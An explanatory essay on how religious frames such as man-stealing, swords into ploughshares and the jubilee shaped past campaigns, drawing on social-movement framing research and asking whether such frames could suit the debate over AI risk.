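# Religious frames in past campaigns and in the debate over AI risk

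## How a religious frame turns a text into a demand

Religious campaigns on public questions have often centred on one idea from scripture or theology. Opponents of nuclear weapons took up Isaiah's prophecy that the nations will beat their swords into ploughshares. Campaigners against the debts of poor countries took up the jubilee, the year when biblical law returned land to its original families and freed bonded labourers. Christian environmentalists speak of stewardship, the belief that people hold the earth in trust from God, and opponents of abortion speak of the sanctity of life. Each idea gave campaigners a name for a wrong and some indication of the remedy.

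Clergy, theologians and lay campaigners now apply other religious ideas to artificial intelligence. Some compare reliance on AI to idolatry, the worship of something made by human hands. Some recall the tower of Babel, whose builders meant it to reach heaven. Others argue from the image of God, the teaching in Genesis 1:26-27 that God made human beings in his own likeness, which gives them a worth that nothing else on earth has. Some of this commentary concerns harms that AI already does, for instance to workers. AI risk means only the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, above all by escaping human control. It is an open question whether any religious idea can do for AI risk what the ploughshare and the jubilee did for earlier causes. One reason for doubt is that a catastrophe that has not happened has no victims for an audience to picture. The central concept sociologists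 of protest use to analyse such questions is the frame.

### What a frame does

The sociologist Erving Goffman used "frame" in 1974 to mean a scheme of interpretation by which people recognise and label what happens around them. Scholars of social movements gave the word a more practical sense. Benford and Snow (2000), reviewing the field in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, describe a protest movement's frames as action-oriented sets of beliefs and meanings that inspire its campaigns and make them seem legitimate. In this sense, a frame is an account of what is wrong, who is responsible and what should happen next.

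Benford and Snow say that people who frame an issue have three tasks. Diagnosis is identifying a problem and assigning blame for it. Prognosis is proposing a remedy and some plan for reaching it. Motivation is giving people who already agree a reason to act.

People who agree on a problem can still disagree about who or what is to blame. Benford's research on the nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s found peace groups quarrelling bitterly over whether to blame moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, an outdated system of states, or one or both of the superpowers. The quarrel mattered because the cause a group blames narrows its choice of remedies. A group that blames arms manufacturers is unlikely to propose the same plan as one that blames moral decline. Benford and Snow find some research that supports this link, but they still treat it as an open empirical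 question.

Campaigns against catastrophe have a difficulty with motivation that other campaigns don't. The disarmament activists Benford studied gave one another four kinds of reason for acting: the threat was severe, time was short, action could work, and acting was right. Stressing severity and urgency weakened the activists' own belief that they could make a difference. They overcame this by developing the language of duty. Religious traditions have plenty of such language, since a believer can consider an act a duty whatever its chances of success.

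Opponents frame the issue too. Their replies, called counter-frames, can put a movement on the defensive for a time and often force it to state its remedy more clearly. In a religious dispute, a counter-frame frequently uses the same text as the frame it opposes to support the opposite conclusion.

### Why some frames convince, and what scripture adds

A frame's resonance is how strongly it convinces and moves a campaign's intended audience. Benford and Snow trace resonance to the frame's credibility and its salience, meaning how much it matters to that audience.

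Credibility depends partly on consistency, both among a movement's claims and between its claims and its conduct. Ordinary Chinese citizens rallied to the student protesters of 1989 in part because the students' behaviour in Tiananmen Square seemed to match their words, while state officials' conduct did not. The audience must also be able to point to something in the world that it reads as evidence, which Benford and Snow call empirical credibility. The claim need not be true. Members of the Heaven's Gate group killed themselves in the belief that a spacecraft was following a comet, which almost nobody else accepted as evidence. The audience must also trust the speakers, so peace groups put former members of the defence establishment, such as Admiral Eugene Carroll, on their platforms.

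A frame is salient when it concerns beliefs central to people's lives, fits their everyday experience, and fits the stories already told in their culture. Benford and Snow give the example of feminist appeals for equality that failed to persuade many Czech women in the 1990s, because the communist state had imposed paid work on them in the name of equality and left them exhausted. For the fit with stories, called narrative fidelity, they cite many studies, including one on the campaign against slavery in eighteenth-century Britain.

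A text that an audience holds sacred meets some of these conditions before a campaign has begun. Its teachings are central to the believer's life by definition. Its stories are already familiar, so a single word, such as Babel, can recall a whole plot and its moral. It also gives standing to the people whose role is to interpret it. Benford and Snow do not discuss scripture in these terms, but the inference follows from their list and fits their observation that a frame's novelty comes less from new ideas than from how activists combine old ones. Price (2003) reviews research on international campaigns in *Transnational Civil Society and Advocacy in World Politics* and similarly reports that new norms take hold more readily when activists can graft them on to norms that people already accept. Once campaigners had put extrajudicial killing on the international agenda, rules against it followed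 quickly, because nobody needed to debate the underlying human rights standards again.

Scripture helps much less with the other conditions. A verse cannot show that a harm is happening or bring a distant harm into the hearer's daily life, and it does not make campaigners live by what they preach. It also does little to persuade people who do not accept its authority, so a campaign that needs their votes has to restate its case in terms they accept.

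Benford and Snow word nearly all of these conditions as hypotheses, so the whole list is tentative. They found little research on consistency and no direct test of centrality. They also report a contrary case, Steve Valocchi's study of the American civil rights movement. He concluded that the success of the movement's "rights" frame over its competitors was decided by which organisations controlled funding, which won the favour of political elites and which suffered repression, rather than by how well each frame fitted the culture.

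### Four questions for any frame

Conditions of resonance concern how well a frame matches its audience. In *Activists beyond Borders* (1998), a study of transnational advocacy networks, the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink argued that two kinds of issue appear most prominently in successful campaigns: bodily harm to vulnerable individuals, and legal equality of opportunity. According to Price, their explanation was that such issues appeal to beliefs and experiences that people share across cultures and political systems. They added that claims of bodily harm are strongest when a short, clear causal chain links the injury to whoever is responsible.

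Most of a test for frames follows from this. Bodily harm to a vulnerable person implies somebody whom an audience can picture, and something that was done to that person. A short causal chain ends in an agent. The rest comes from the task of proposing a remedy, because a campaign that has named a victim, an act and an agent must still ask the agent for something, and must be able to tell whether it has got it. Put as questions, the test asks:

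1. Who is harmed?
2. By what act?
3. By whom?
4. What would count as stopping?

The answer to the last question is the campaign's demand, which here means a request to a named actor whose compliance others can check. "Close this plant by March" is a demand, but "respect creation" is an exhortation.

Good answers to the four questions do not guarantee victory. The books Price reviews attribute much of the success of campaigns to circumstances that have nothing to do with the issue: leaders who care about their country's reputation, organised allies inside the country and, for several campaigns of the 1990s, left-of-centre governments that happened to hold power across the Western democracies. A campaign can also win with poor answers. Price emphasises Matthew Evangelista's history of the scientists who lobbied both Cold War governments on nuclear testing and missile defence. Specialists had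 long thought state security the least promising area for activists, but Evangelista credits the scientists with real influence there, which they owed more to expertise and access than to any picture of a suffering victim. The four questions therefore indicate how easily a frame can turn into a popular demand, but a campaign may reach its goal in other ways.

### "Man-stealing": the questions applied to the slave trade

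Antislavery writers had a text that closely fitted their case in Exodus 21:16, which prescribes death for anyone who steals a man, whether the thief has sold his captive or still holds him. The King James Bible lists "menstealers" among the lawless and profane in 1 Timothy 1:10, where several modern translations have "slave traders" or "enslavers". Samuel Sewall, a Boston judge, quoted the Exodus verse in an early American tract against slavery, *The Selling of Joseph* (1700), and antislavery writers on both sides of the Atlantic repeated the charge of man-stealing until the American Civil War.

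The word "trade" described a slave merchant's voyage as business, while "man-stealing" described it as a crime. The crime was seizing and selling a person, so the captive was both the victim and the stolen goods. Responsibility began with the raider on the African coast, and the biblical words about a captive still in the thief's hand helped writers extend it along a short chain to the captain who bought the captive, the merchant who financed the captain and the planter who took delivery. It was equally clear that stopping the crime meant ending the voyages. A legislature could order that and its officers could enforce it by inspecting ships, as Britain's did after Parliament outlawed the trade in 1807. Sewall's title added a story that every churchgoer knew, that of Joseph, whose brothers sold him to merchants on their way to Egypt.

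Defenders of slavery answered from the same Bible. Abraham had owned slaves. Leviticus 25:44-46 permits Israelites to buy slaves from the nations around them and leave them to their children. Ephesians 6:5 tells slaves to obey their masters, and in the Letter to Philemon Paul sends the slave Onesimus back to his owner. In 1788 Raymund Harris, a priest in Liverpool, then a major slaving port, published a pamphlet arguing from scripture that the slave trade itself was lawful. This was a strong case for anyone who went by explicit permissions. Its opponents had one prohibition and had to show that it governed the other passages.

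Much of the dispute was over what counted as stealing. A defender of slavery could agree that kidnapping deserved death and still deny that a planter had kidnapped anybody, if the planter had bought his slaves in an open market or inherited them from his father. Sewall was already answering the argument that the captives were lawful prisoners of African wars. More than a century later, the American abolitionist Theodore Weld argued in *The Bible Against Slavery* (1837) that the offence in Exodus was making a human being into property, so even a planter who had bought or inherited his slaves committed it for as long as he held them.

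Weld needed that argument because the questions about act and agent are much harder to answer for an inherited institution than for a voyage. Ketelaars, in *What Strikes the Responsive Chord?*, a 2016 study of protest, cites research by Drew Halfmann and Michael Young on the change in American opinion. Before the 1830s most antislavery advocates assumed that Southern slaveholders had inherited an evil system and would gradually abolish it. On this view slavery had victims but no culprit, and the remedy was patience. From 1830 abolitionists called slavery a national sin and circulated gruesome depictions of its cruelties. These depictions showed audiences particular acts and attacked the belief that slaveholders were good Christians who treated their slaves well.

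### The circularity objection

The end of the British slave trade does not by itself show that its opponents' term for it, "man-stealing", resonated. We would need separate evidence of that to argue that the term's resonance helped the campaign succeed.

Benford, one of the theory's founders, made this complaint in *An Insider's Critique of the Social Movement Framing Perspective* (1997). He wrote that he and his colleagues tended to start from a successful mobilisation, work back to the frames its activists had used, and then posit a causal link between the two. They had not demonstrated that frames affect mobilisation, and they lacked studies of frames that had failed to move anyone. Instead they had catalogued frames. Benford listed several dozen that scholars had named, including "doomsday" and "runaway technology", and concluded that the term had become a cliché.

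There are similar doubts about research on international campaigns. Price sees some merit in the criticism that scholars neglect failures, but he thinks it far from fatal and credits Keck and Sikkink with considering failed campaigns. He is more reserved about "cultural match", the idea that a campaign succeeds when its message suits the culture of the country it addresses. This idea has strong support as an explanation of past outcomes but has been less successful at predicting them. In March 1999 the political scientist Jeffrey Checkel published an article predicting that German culture would make the country highly resistant to meaningful change in its citizenship policy for immigrants, but such a change came that May. Price points out that activists partly shape the cultures in which they campaign.

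Researchers can avoid this circularity by measuring resonance separately from a campaign's outcome. Experimenters can give different messages to different groups at random, as some have done with appeals to environmental stewardship. Ketelaars used a survey of demonstrators. Between 2009 and 2012, she and other researchers on an international project handed out more than 20,000 questionnaires to participants in 29 street demonstrations in Belgium, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, and about three in ten came back. She analysed the answers of the 5,495 people who responded to all three open questions: why they had taken part, who or what was to blame, and what should be done. Ketelaars and her coders also broke the organisers' leaflets into 583 separate claims and counted how many demonstrators at each event had written down each claim in their own words. On this measure, a claim resonated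 to the extent that people repeated it unprompted.

The clearest result is that respondents were more likely to share organisers' blame when its target was specific. When organisers blamed a particular person, party or organisation, an average of 35 per cent of respondents did the same. The figure was 22 per cent for a broader actor, such as "banks", and 13 per cent for an abstract cause, such as "the economic system". These figures come from a statistical model that allows for the issue, the country and the prominence of the claim. Respondents also took up claims that touched on people's daily lives more often than distant or technical ones (13 per cent against 7).

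Almost half of the respondents wrote down a claim from the headline or main slogan, while 13 per cent wrote down a secondary claim. The more claims a leaflet contained, the less often respondents mentioned each one, and nobody mentioned 15 per cent of the claims. These results seem to support the habit of building a campaign on one idea. They also suggest an advantage for slogans drawn from scripture, because they are short, although Ketelaars did not study religious language.

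Her comparison of two Dutch student protests against the same education cuts gives an idea of the size of the effect. The same main organisers staged both, eight months apart. In Amsterdam they spoke largely of the knowledge economy and blamed the government and politics in general. In The Hague they spoke more of students' own prospects and blamed a political party and the responsible state secretary, Halbe Zijlstra, by name. The average claim reached 12.5 per cent of the protesters in The Hague and 8.7 per cent in Amsterdam. For claims about blame alone, the figures were closer, at 24 and 22 per cent, so the evidence for naming a culprit comes much more from the full sample than from this pair.

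The question "by whom?" therefore has the firmest independent support of the four. The study also suggests why some causes struggle to answer it. Only 18 per cent of the claims in environmental leaflets concerned daily life, compared with 61 per cent in leaflets against austerity, and environmental demonstrators were less likely to repeat their organisers' account of who was to blame. Ketelaars finds this unsurprising, since people could blame many actors and causes for environmental problems. The evidence on "who is harmed?" is more indirect. The daily-life claims in her study concerned the protesters' own circumstances, whereas British abolitionists campaigned for strangers an ocean away. Psychologists have studied sympathy for distant victims through experiments on identifiable victims.

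Ketelaars acknowledges the limits of her design. She surveyed each crowd once, so she cannot tell whether demonstrators had adopted the organisers' arguments or had already held the same views. She has no data on people who stayed at home. The project also covered only events at which it expected at least two thousand participants, so every campaign in the sample had already drawn a large crowd. Her study partly answers Benford's objection because it does not define resonance as success, but it still leaves out the failed frames that he wanted studied. Ketelaars thinks that frames which do not appeal to demonstrators will probably not move anyone else. That is a reasonable guess, but it does not show whether the frames that demonstrators repeat would also persuade people who have never joined a march.

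## Swords into ploughshares: a prophecy used against nuclear weapons

The prophecy of swords and ploughshares appears twice in the Hebrew Bible, in Isaiah 2:2-4 and, almost word for word, in Micah 4:1-3. In *Isaiah*, as published by the US Conference of Catholic Bishops, the nations "shall beat their swords into plowshares and their spears into pruning hooks". A ploughshare is the part of a plough that cuts the soil. According to the notes on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, the Hebrew word means the iron points that tipped wooden ploughs. The prophet was describing ordinary blacksmith's work that puts the same iron to a new use.

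### A promise about the nations

In the prophecy, the hill of the Jerusalem temple will rise above all other mountains "in days to come," and the nations will stream to it to learn God's ways. God will judge between them and settle their disputes. Only then will they turn their weapons into tools and give up training for war. They will do this themselves, without anyone disarming them by force.

Every verb in these lines describes the future, so the passage is grammatically a promise and does not order any king to melt down his weapons. Hans Walter Wolff, a German Old Testament scholar who favoured disarmament, accepted this. Wolff (1987), in *Use of the Bible in Theology*, translated the opening as "in days to come, at the passing of this age" and took it to mean an entirely new time that is still hidden. Anyone who uses the prophecy against a present government therefore has to explain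 why the nations should disarm before they have accepted a common judge.

In the next verse, the prophet turns from the nations to his own people, the house of Jacob, and calls on them to walk by God's light. Micah similarly has Israel declare that it will walk in the name of its God, whatever other peoples do. A believer can reasonably conclude from these verses that those who expect such a future should begin to live by it now.

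The prophecy by itself answers only one of the four questions, what would count as stopping, and it does so with an image a child can understand. It has no victim or culprit, since every nation in it owns swords. Campaigners therefore had to supply much of the rest themselves, and people on both sides of the Cold War could use the image without accusing only one side.

### Joel's reversal

The prophet Joel reversed the image in Joel 3:10 (4:10 in Hebrew Bibles), where warriors are told to beat their ploughshares into swords and their pruning hooks into spears. Trutz Rendtorff, a Protestant theologian, used the verse as a counter-frame in October 1983, when West Germans were arguing over new American missiles. After the theologian and peace activist Dorothee Sölle mentioned Isaiah's ploughshares in an interview with the magazine *Der Spiegel*, Rendtorff asked her which prophet they should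 listen to, and said that such texts do not relieve anyone of making an individual decision.

Wolff answered him from the context of the passage in Joel. There God summons the nations that have mistreated Israel and tells them to arm completely, down to the weaklings, after which he will judge and shatter them. Wolff read the order to forge swords as sarcasm aimed at powers that trust in their armaments, and concluded that both prophets announced an end to the wars of the nations.

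Other scholars find more disagreement between Isaiah and Joel. According to *The Prophetic Combat for Peace*, an article in the journal *The Way*, the two prophets lived centuries apart and judged war and peace differently. *Swords into Plowshares or Plowshares into Swords*, a study of Isaiah and the twelve shorter prophetic books, treats their passages as opposing sides of a major biblical debate about world peace.

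Even so, Joel is a poor proof-text for rearmament, because the people who arm in his prophecy are God's enemies and they lose. Rendtorff's underlying point, that Isaiah 2 contains no instruction to a government whose rivals are still armed, is harder to dismiss. Wolff had to look elsewhere for one, and found a pattern across the prophets. Isaiah condemns those who trust in chariots. In a single passage, Hosea rejects both relying on war horses and calling the work of one's hands a god, which anticipates later descriptions of nuclear weapons as idols. Zechariah 9:10 comes closest to a biblical case for one side disarming first, because the coming king removes the chariots and war horses of his own people before he commands peace to the nations.

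### The East German patch

In 1980 Harald Bretschneider, a Protestant youth pastor in Dresden, needed a symbol for ten days of peace services that the East German churches were planning for November. The state conscripted young men and had recently introduced military instruction in schools, and teachers threatened the careers of pupils who would not sign up for longer military service. Bretschneider had a personal reason to take on the work, because his mother had pulled him out of a burning house on 13 February 1945, the night the bombing of Dresden began.

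Bretschneider (2018), in *Richtigstellung* ("correction"), explained how he chose the verse and the picture. In 1953 Erich Honecker, who later led East Germany, had ruled that church youth groups were for praying and reading the Bible, so the church could circulate a Bible verse. For the picture, Bretschneider chose a sculpture by the Soviet artist Yevgeny Vuchetich of a muscular smith hammering a sword into a ploughshare. The Soviet Union had given a copy to the United Nations in 1959. Bretschneider thought that not even the East German state could object to a biblical sculpture by a Russian that stood in both Moscow and New York. Some colleagues smiled at the choice, and one youth pastor predicted that teenagers would reject it as far too Soviet.

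Bretschneider had the image printed on fleece bookmarks, because this counted as textile finishing and needed no permit from the censors. Teenagers cut the smith out and sewed him on to their parkas. For the second round of services, in November 1981, Bretschneider ordered 100,000 bookmarks and 100,000 patches. The patch bore the reference "Micha 4", so anyone who asked could look up the text.

In 1982 East Germany's ruling party banned the motto and the patch. The ban was embarrassing because the patch showed a sculpture from the Soviet Union, the state's chief ally, but that did not protect the people who wore it. According to Bretschneider, teachers and police told wearers that "undifferentiated" pacifism was hostile to peace, that the patches were Western imports, and that they undermined the will to serve. Officials did not dispute the prophecy, but claimed that the socialist states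 and their armies stood for peace. Some head teachers cut the patches off with scissors. Pupils who refused to give them up could lose an apprenticeship or a place at school or university. According to the Robert-Havemann-Gesellschaft, an archive of the East German opposition, thousands suffered reprisals.

Bretschneider has claimed that a Bible verse young people lived by made the dictatorship totter. He was a participant judging long afterwards, and his own account also shows how effectively schools could enforce the ban. He had read the verse from the start as practical advice. In his telling, King Hezekiah trusted the prophets over his military advisers when the Assyrians besieged Jerusalem in about 701 BC, and the besiegers withdrew. Wolff dated the prophecy to after the Babylonians destroyed the temple, more than a century later, so its connection to the siege is historically doubtful.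 But the story gave Bretschneider an example of a government that had listened to its prophets.

The patch carried no demand, but another Dresden pastor, Christoph Wonneberger, and his friends made one in May 1981. *Aufruf von 1981 zum Sozialen Friedensdienst (SoFD)* (Wonneberger 1981) called on the East German parliament to amend the 1962 conscription law and create a "social peace service". At the time, men who objected to bearing arms could serve only as construction soldiers inside the army. Under the proposal, they would work in hospitals, care homes and services for addicts or released prisoners. They would serve 24 months, six more than ordinary conscripts, partly to show their commitment and partly to deter shirkers.

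This was a demand in the strict sense, with an addressee and a text that parliament could pass or reject. Wonneberger based it on "reverence for life" and the shortage of care workers, and did not quote Isaiah or Micah. The official church bodies declined to take it to parliament because they feared for their relations with the state. Wonneberger's group circulated it as a chain letter that reached thousands of people, but gave up after about a year under pressure from the state and the church leadership. Meanwhile, the authorities had connected the patch with the proposal. One argument Bretschneider heard against the patch was that it was the emblem of a forbidden peace service.

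Bretschneider recalled that East German teenagers saw themselves as the soldiers who would die if war came, so they did not have to imagine a distant victim. They feared nuclear weapons more, but their demand concerned their own conscription by the state. A parliament could meet it by changing the law, without waiting for Washington or Moscow.

### The Plowshares Eight

Catholic pacifists in the United States tried to carry out the prophecy themselves. In September 1980 eight people, among them the priest Daniel Berrigan and his brother Philip, a former priest, entered a General Electric plant at King of Prussia, Pennsylvania. *Strategic Changes and Cultural Adaptations* (Nepstad and Vinthagen, 2008) describes how they beat on Mark 12A re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry nuclear warheads to their targets, with household hammers. They then poured their own blood over documents and knelt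 to pray until the police arrested them. A court sentenced them to five to ten years in prison, but after a decade of appeals a judge reduced the sentences to time served. About 50 similar actions followed in the United States.

The Berrigans' use of hammers came from Isaiah's prophecy that people would beat their swords into ploughshares. To justify destroying property, which many Catholics and fellow pacifists found hard to accept, they turned to the story of Jesus driving the money-changers out of the Jerusalem Temple. They pointed out that he had stopped the money-changers' business for the day rather than asking them for lower rates.

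With their hammers, the activists applied the prophecy to a particular building, the company that owned it, and the objects it made. The war they feared was in the future, so they also had to identify a wrong in the present. Carol Gilbert, a Dominican nun who took part in a later action, described that wrong in a statement quoted in Nepstad's *Religion and War Resistance in the Plowshares Movement*: "Any nuclear weapon, even by its very existence, is a crime of genocide." She compared herself to someone who might have stopped the trains that ran, also legally, to the Nazi gas chambers.

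A defender of nuclear deterrence would reply that the trains carried people to their deaths, whereas a missile in its silo has killed nobody and is kept there so that it never has to be fired. Gilbert's claim holds only if being ready to commit mass killing counts as a crime already under way. Many people who loathe nuclear weapons do not accept that, and the verse gives them no reason to, because Isaiah's swords are ordinary weapons that every nation has.

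The Plowshares Eight also began the disarmament themselves, on a handful of nose cones, rather than making a request that someone else could grant. General Electric went on making more, but the activists did not consider this a failure. Hasse Leander, a Swedish member of the movement, reported that Americans in it thought results were in God's hands and that their own role was to witness to the truth.

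### The verse abroad

Activists in Sweden and Britain copied the American actions but soon found they had to change them. Nepstad and Vinthagen compared the two countries using interviews, court records and newsletters. Nepstad spent three years studying the movement, and Vinthagen had been a Plowshares activist for nearly 15 years and helped found the Swedish branch. Their backgrounds gave them unusual access, but Vinthagen was also explaining the collapse of his own organisation.

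In Sweden, which exported conventional arms and had no nuclear weapons, about 4 per cent of people went to church. One group poured pig's blood during an action, and the smell made the guard dogs aggressive. Leander thought that blood also suggested religious fanaticism and needlessly alienated the other side. The Swedes stopped using blood but kept the hammer. They also stopped presenting the actions as fulfilling a prophecy, and drew on Gandhi, Thoreau and international law to argue that militarism depends on citizens' obedience. Per Herngren, who had helped to damage a missile launcher in Florida in 1984, wrote that one Pershing II missile could annihilate his home city of Gothenburg, but that his "small, ridiculous hammer" had made it impossible to fire the missile from that launcher.

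By the late 1990s Britain had two ploughshares movements. A small group that called itself "orthodox" kept the use of blood, the biblical reasoning and the readiness for long prison terms, and carried out four actions in a decade. Trident Plowshares, which Angie Zelter and others set up to oppose the submarines at Faslane in Scotland, kept the name but little of the religion. It told recruits in its handbook that the name came from Hebrew scripture but that the movement was neither Christian nor Jewish. Its supporters could join blockades, where the usual penalty was a fine of about £50, and it claimed 2,240 arrests by 2008. Its founders wanted to disarm "the public mind" as well as the submarines, and Pope Leo XIV has since stretched the word in a similar way in his call to "disarm" AI.

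Nepstad and Vinthagen conclude that the orthodox actions were too religious to resonate in a largely secular country. Their evidence also points to other causes. The orthodox group asked for far greater sacrifices and had hardly any communities to support its prisoners. The Swedes had removed most of the religion and still collapsed by 2000, after years of argument over how to run their organisation. British organisers avoided such arguments by setting the rules before they recruited anyone. The comparison suggests that biblical reasoning narrowed the pool of recruits in these countries, but that removing it did not by itself create a movement.

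The movement won its first full acquittal in a case where the jury could identify the victims. In 1996 three women broke into a British Aerospace factory and damaged an attack aircraft bound for the Indonesian military, whose occupation of East Timor had killed around a third of the population. They left a video there documenting their earlier, lawful attempts to stop the sale. In court they pleaded necessity, the defence that a person may break a law to prevent a greater and imminent harm. The jury acquitted them and a fourth woman charged with conspiracy.

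Nuclear weapons were a harder case. Trident Plowshares relied on an advisory opinion, also from 1996, in which the International Court of Justice said that the use or threat of nuclear weapons would generally break the laws of war. The judges did not decide whether this applied in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake, and governments say they keep the weapons for that case. Some Trident activists were still acquitted.

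### The freeze and the bishops

The largest American campaign of the period did not use scripture. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, drafted a call for the United States and the Soviet Union to simultaneously stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Evangelista and Crawford, in *Randall Forsberg and the Path to Peace*, describe her as a founder of a movement that acknowledged people's fear of nuclear war and gave them hope of averting it. In June 1982 between half a million and a million people rallied for disarmament in New York, and that autumn voters approved resolutions supporting such a freeze in most of the states that held referendums.

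The freeze campaign addressed its demand to the United States and the Soviet Union, and each could check whether the other had complied, at least for the tests and missile deployments that satellites and seismographs could detect. People could understand the demand, like the prophecy, without settling who had started the arms race, but they did not have to believe in a prophecy to support it. The demand was also more modest than the prophecy, because both countries would have kept every warhead they already had.

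President Reagan attacked it with a religious argument of his own. Speaking to the National Association of Evangelicals in March 1983, he urged his audience to resist the pride of declaring themselves above the quarrel and blaming both sides equally, and he called the Soviet Union an evil empire. Bretschneider had taught the opposite in his peace services, which he timed to end on the Protestant day of repentance because he thought Christians should not look for guilt only in others.

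The US Catholic bishops published a pastoral letter, *The Challenge of Peace*, two months after Reagan's speech. They discussed peace in scripture at some length but acknowledged that the Bible gave no detailed answers to their questions. They based their judgments instead on the just-war tradition, Christian reasoning about when a war is permissible and how soldiers may fight it. The two rules that mattered most were never to attack civilians deliberately and never to cause harm out of proportion to the good expected.

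The bishops concluded from these that no state could justify bombing cities on purpose, even in retaliation, and said they could imagine no situation that would justify using nuclear weapons first. They differed sharply from Gilbert on possession, accepting deterrence for the time being, on strict conditions, as a step towards disarmament. The letter also recommended agreements to halt the testing, production and deployment of new nuclear systems. An earlier draft had weakened "halt" to "curb", which would have let almost any government claim that it was complying, and the assembled bishops voted to restore the stronger word.

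Just-war reasoning gave the bishops a list of forbidden acts, which Isaiah does not provide. It also let them make arguments to generals and legislators that did not depend on accepting a prophecy. But the resulting position was too complex to fit on a patch, because the letter permitted the weapons provisionally while condemning most conceivable uses of them.

*Disarmament Movements in the United States* (Clotfelter 1986) relates the surge in activism of 1981-83 to the Reagan administration's hostility towards the Soviet Union and its occasional suggestions that a nuclear war could be fought and won. The sociologist David Meyer similarly finds that movements against nuclear weapons come in waves that follow changes in world politics, technology and strategy. The wording of the freeze and the bishops' reasoning do not explain why so many people became active at that moment, and neither does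 the prophecy, which was equally available in the quiet years.

### Survivors as present victims

Nobody could name the future victims of a nuclear war, but campaigners had living witnesses in the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whom the Japanese call *hibakusha*. In 1955 Kiyoshi Tanimoto, a Methodist minister in Hiroshima, and the American editor Norman Cousins brought 25 young women to New York for surgery on burns from the bomb. American newspapers called them the Hiroshima Maidens. In June 1982 Senji Yamaguchi, whom the Nagasaki bomb had burned when he was 14, addressed the United Nations and held up a photograph of his scarred body. Members of the survivors' organisation, Nihon Hidankyo, were still giving such testimony when it won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2024.

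A survivor's testimony gave the campaign's audience a particular person to picture. It was also evidence that the predicted harm was real, because that harm had already happened on a smaller scale. Listeners only had to infer from what the bomb did to this person what other bombs would do to them. The comparison understated the danger of later bombs, since a single warhead in a Mark 12A had more than 20 times the explosive power of the Hiroshima bomb.

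Survivors' testimony could not easily settle who was to blame. The United States had dropped the bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many Americans believed that this had ended the war and saved lives. Campaigners in the 1980s also wanted to restrain the Soviet Union as well as the United States. The testimony therefore worked best as an argument against anyone using nuclear weapons again, but it did not refute the claim that deterrence was preventing their use.

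American Plowshares activists also argued that the arms race was already hurting the poor by taking money that could have paid for schools and social programmes. Many of them lived in communities that ran soup kitchens and shelters, where they met poor people every day. Nepstad and Vinthagen found that this argument did not transfer well to Sweden, where the welfare state already provided for people in need.

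### Severity, duty and small fines

The physician Helen Caldicott and other campaigners gave a talk that activists called the "bombing run", which described in detail what a nuclear explosion would do to the audience's own city. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Scared stiff* (1986), such talks had numbed many people, and campaigners would do better to appeal to anger, love and hope and to offer people something to do. Benford found that dwelling on the severity of the threat also weakened activists' own confidence.

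Fear was still part of what moved people. *Determinants and Distinguishing Variables of Pro-Disarmament Behavior and Responsible Environmental Behavior* (Nemiroff and McKenzie-Mohr, 1992) reports a survey of 140 adults about the arms race and another 140 about the environment. A sense of threat helped distinguish activists from other people, as did a belief that their tactics could work and a feeling of moral responsibility. A single survey cannot show whether those beliefs led people to act or resulted from it.

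The Plowshares movement took the appeal to duty to an extreme. Members who thought that the results were up to God could hammer on a warhead, go to prison and do it again, even with no sign that the arms race was slowing. Leander saw a drawback in this, because he thought that American activists cared little how the rest of society received their actions, and that most Swedes would change their methods if they saw that nothing was changing.

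Trident Plowshares relied less on duty and reduced the risks of taking part. Few of its members got near a submarine, since they usually told the police in advance when they were coming. Its organisers argued that hundreds of people willing to try would still put pressure on the government. Nepstad and Vinthagen think these low-risk actions, which typically led to a fine no larger than the one for speeding, let people feel they were having a real effect without great personal sacrifice.

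## Jubilee: a biblical law used against debt

The jubilee is a law, with a date, people who benefit and people who must give something up. It therefore gave campaigners against the debts of poor countries a much more concrete demand than the Plowshares activists had found in Isaiah's prophecy of a distant future. The campaigners still had to alter the law considerably to apply it to loans to governments.

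### What the law releases

The main text on the jubilee is Leviticus 25. After forty-nine years, the Israelites are to sound a ram's horn and keep a fiftieth year in which nobody sows or reaps. In a *General Audience*, John Paul II (1999) noted that families also recovered land they had sold, and that Israelites enslaved to a compatriot because of debt went free. The land belonged to God, so no family could sell it permanently.

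A buyer knew in advance that he would have to return the land at the jubilee. Under Leviticus 25:15-16, the price of a field depends on the number of harvests left before then, so the buyer was in effect leasing the land. When the lease ended, he had received everything he had paid for.

Deuteronomy 15 requires every creditor to release fellow Israelites from their debts every seventh year. The jubilee law in Leviticus 25 does not cancel loans, but modern campaigners usually merged the two chapters. The United States Catholic Conference's *A Jubilee Call for Debt Forgiveness* (1999), for example, describes the jubilee as a time to free slaves, return land and forgive debts.

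Both chapters exclude foreigners. Deuteronomy 15:3 allows an Israelite to go on collecting from a foreigner. Leviticus 25 frees only Israelite slaves, and defenders of slavery quoted its rule on foreign slaves. On a literal reading, the law does not cover a loan from the United States to Mozambique.

It is also doubtful whether anyone ever kept the jubilee. The Jesuit magazine *America* reported in March 2000 that biblical scholars could find no evidence that ancient Israel had done so. Babylonian kings did cancel debts, but by occasional decree rather than on a fixed schedule. There is better evidence for the seven-year rule, although much of that evidence concerns people avoiding the rule. Deuteronomy 15:9 warns lenders not to turn away a poor neighbour because the year of release is near. According to the Mishnah, the early code of rabbinic law, the sage Hillel found that people were refusing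 to lend anyway, so he introduced a document that let creditors collect after the seventh year.

### From households to governments

Several people proposed a jubilee for poor countries at about the same time. In 1990, an all-African council of churches asked for a year of jubilee to cancel the continent's debts (Lysaught 2015, *Roman Catholic Teaching On International Debt*). In the same year Martin Dent, a lecturer at Keele University in England and a former colonial officer in Nigeria, coined the name Jubilee 2000. In 1993 he joined Bill Peters, a retired British High Commissioner in Malawi who had been lobbying on debt separately. The Berkley Center's *Bankers and prophets* reports a different account by the researcher David Roodman, who thinks the idea probably began with Isabel Carter, an evangelical Christian.

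Dent applied the Jubilee to countries instead of households. In *Harvest Time for Jubilee 2000*, Dent (2000) recalled wanting to cancel all or nearly all the debt of countries with an annual income per head below $765, and part of the debt of those between $765 and $2,000. His proposal dropped the biblical law's distinction between Israelites and foreigners. John Paul II gave a theological reason for doing so. He argued that if God owns the land and gave it for the benefit of the whole community, then the world's resources are meant for everyone.

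Under the biblical law, a family that recovered its field could plough it, but debt relief for a government helps poor families only if the government spends the savings on them. Dent therefore attached conditions requiring governments to spend the savings on services such as health and education, and to recover money that former rulers had stolen and invested abroad.

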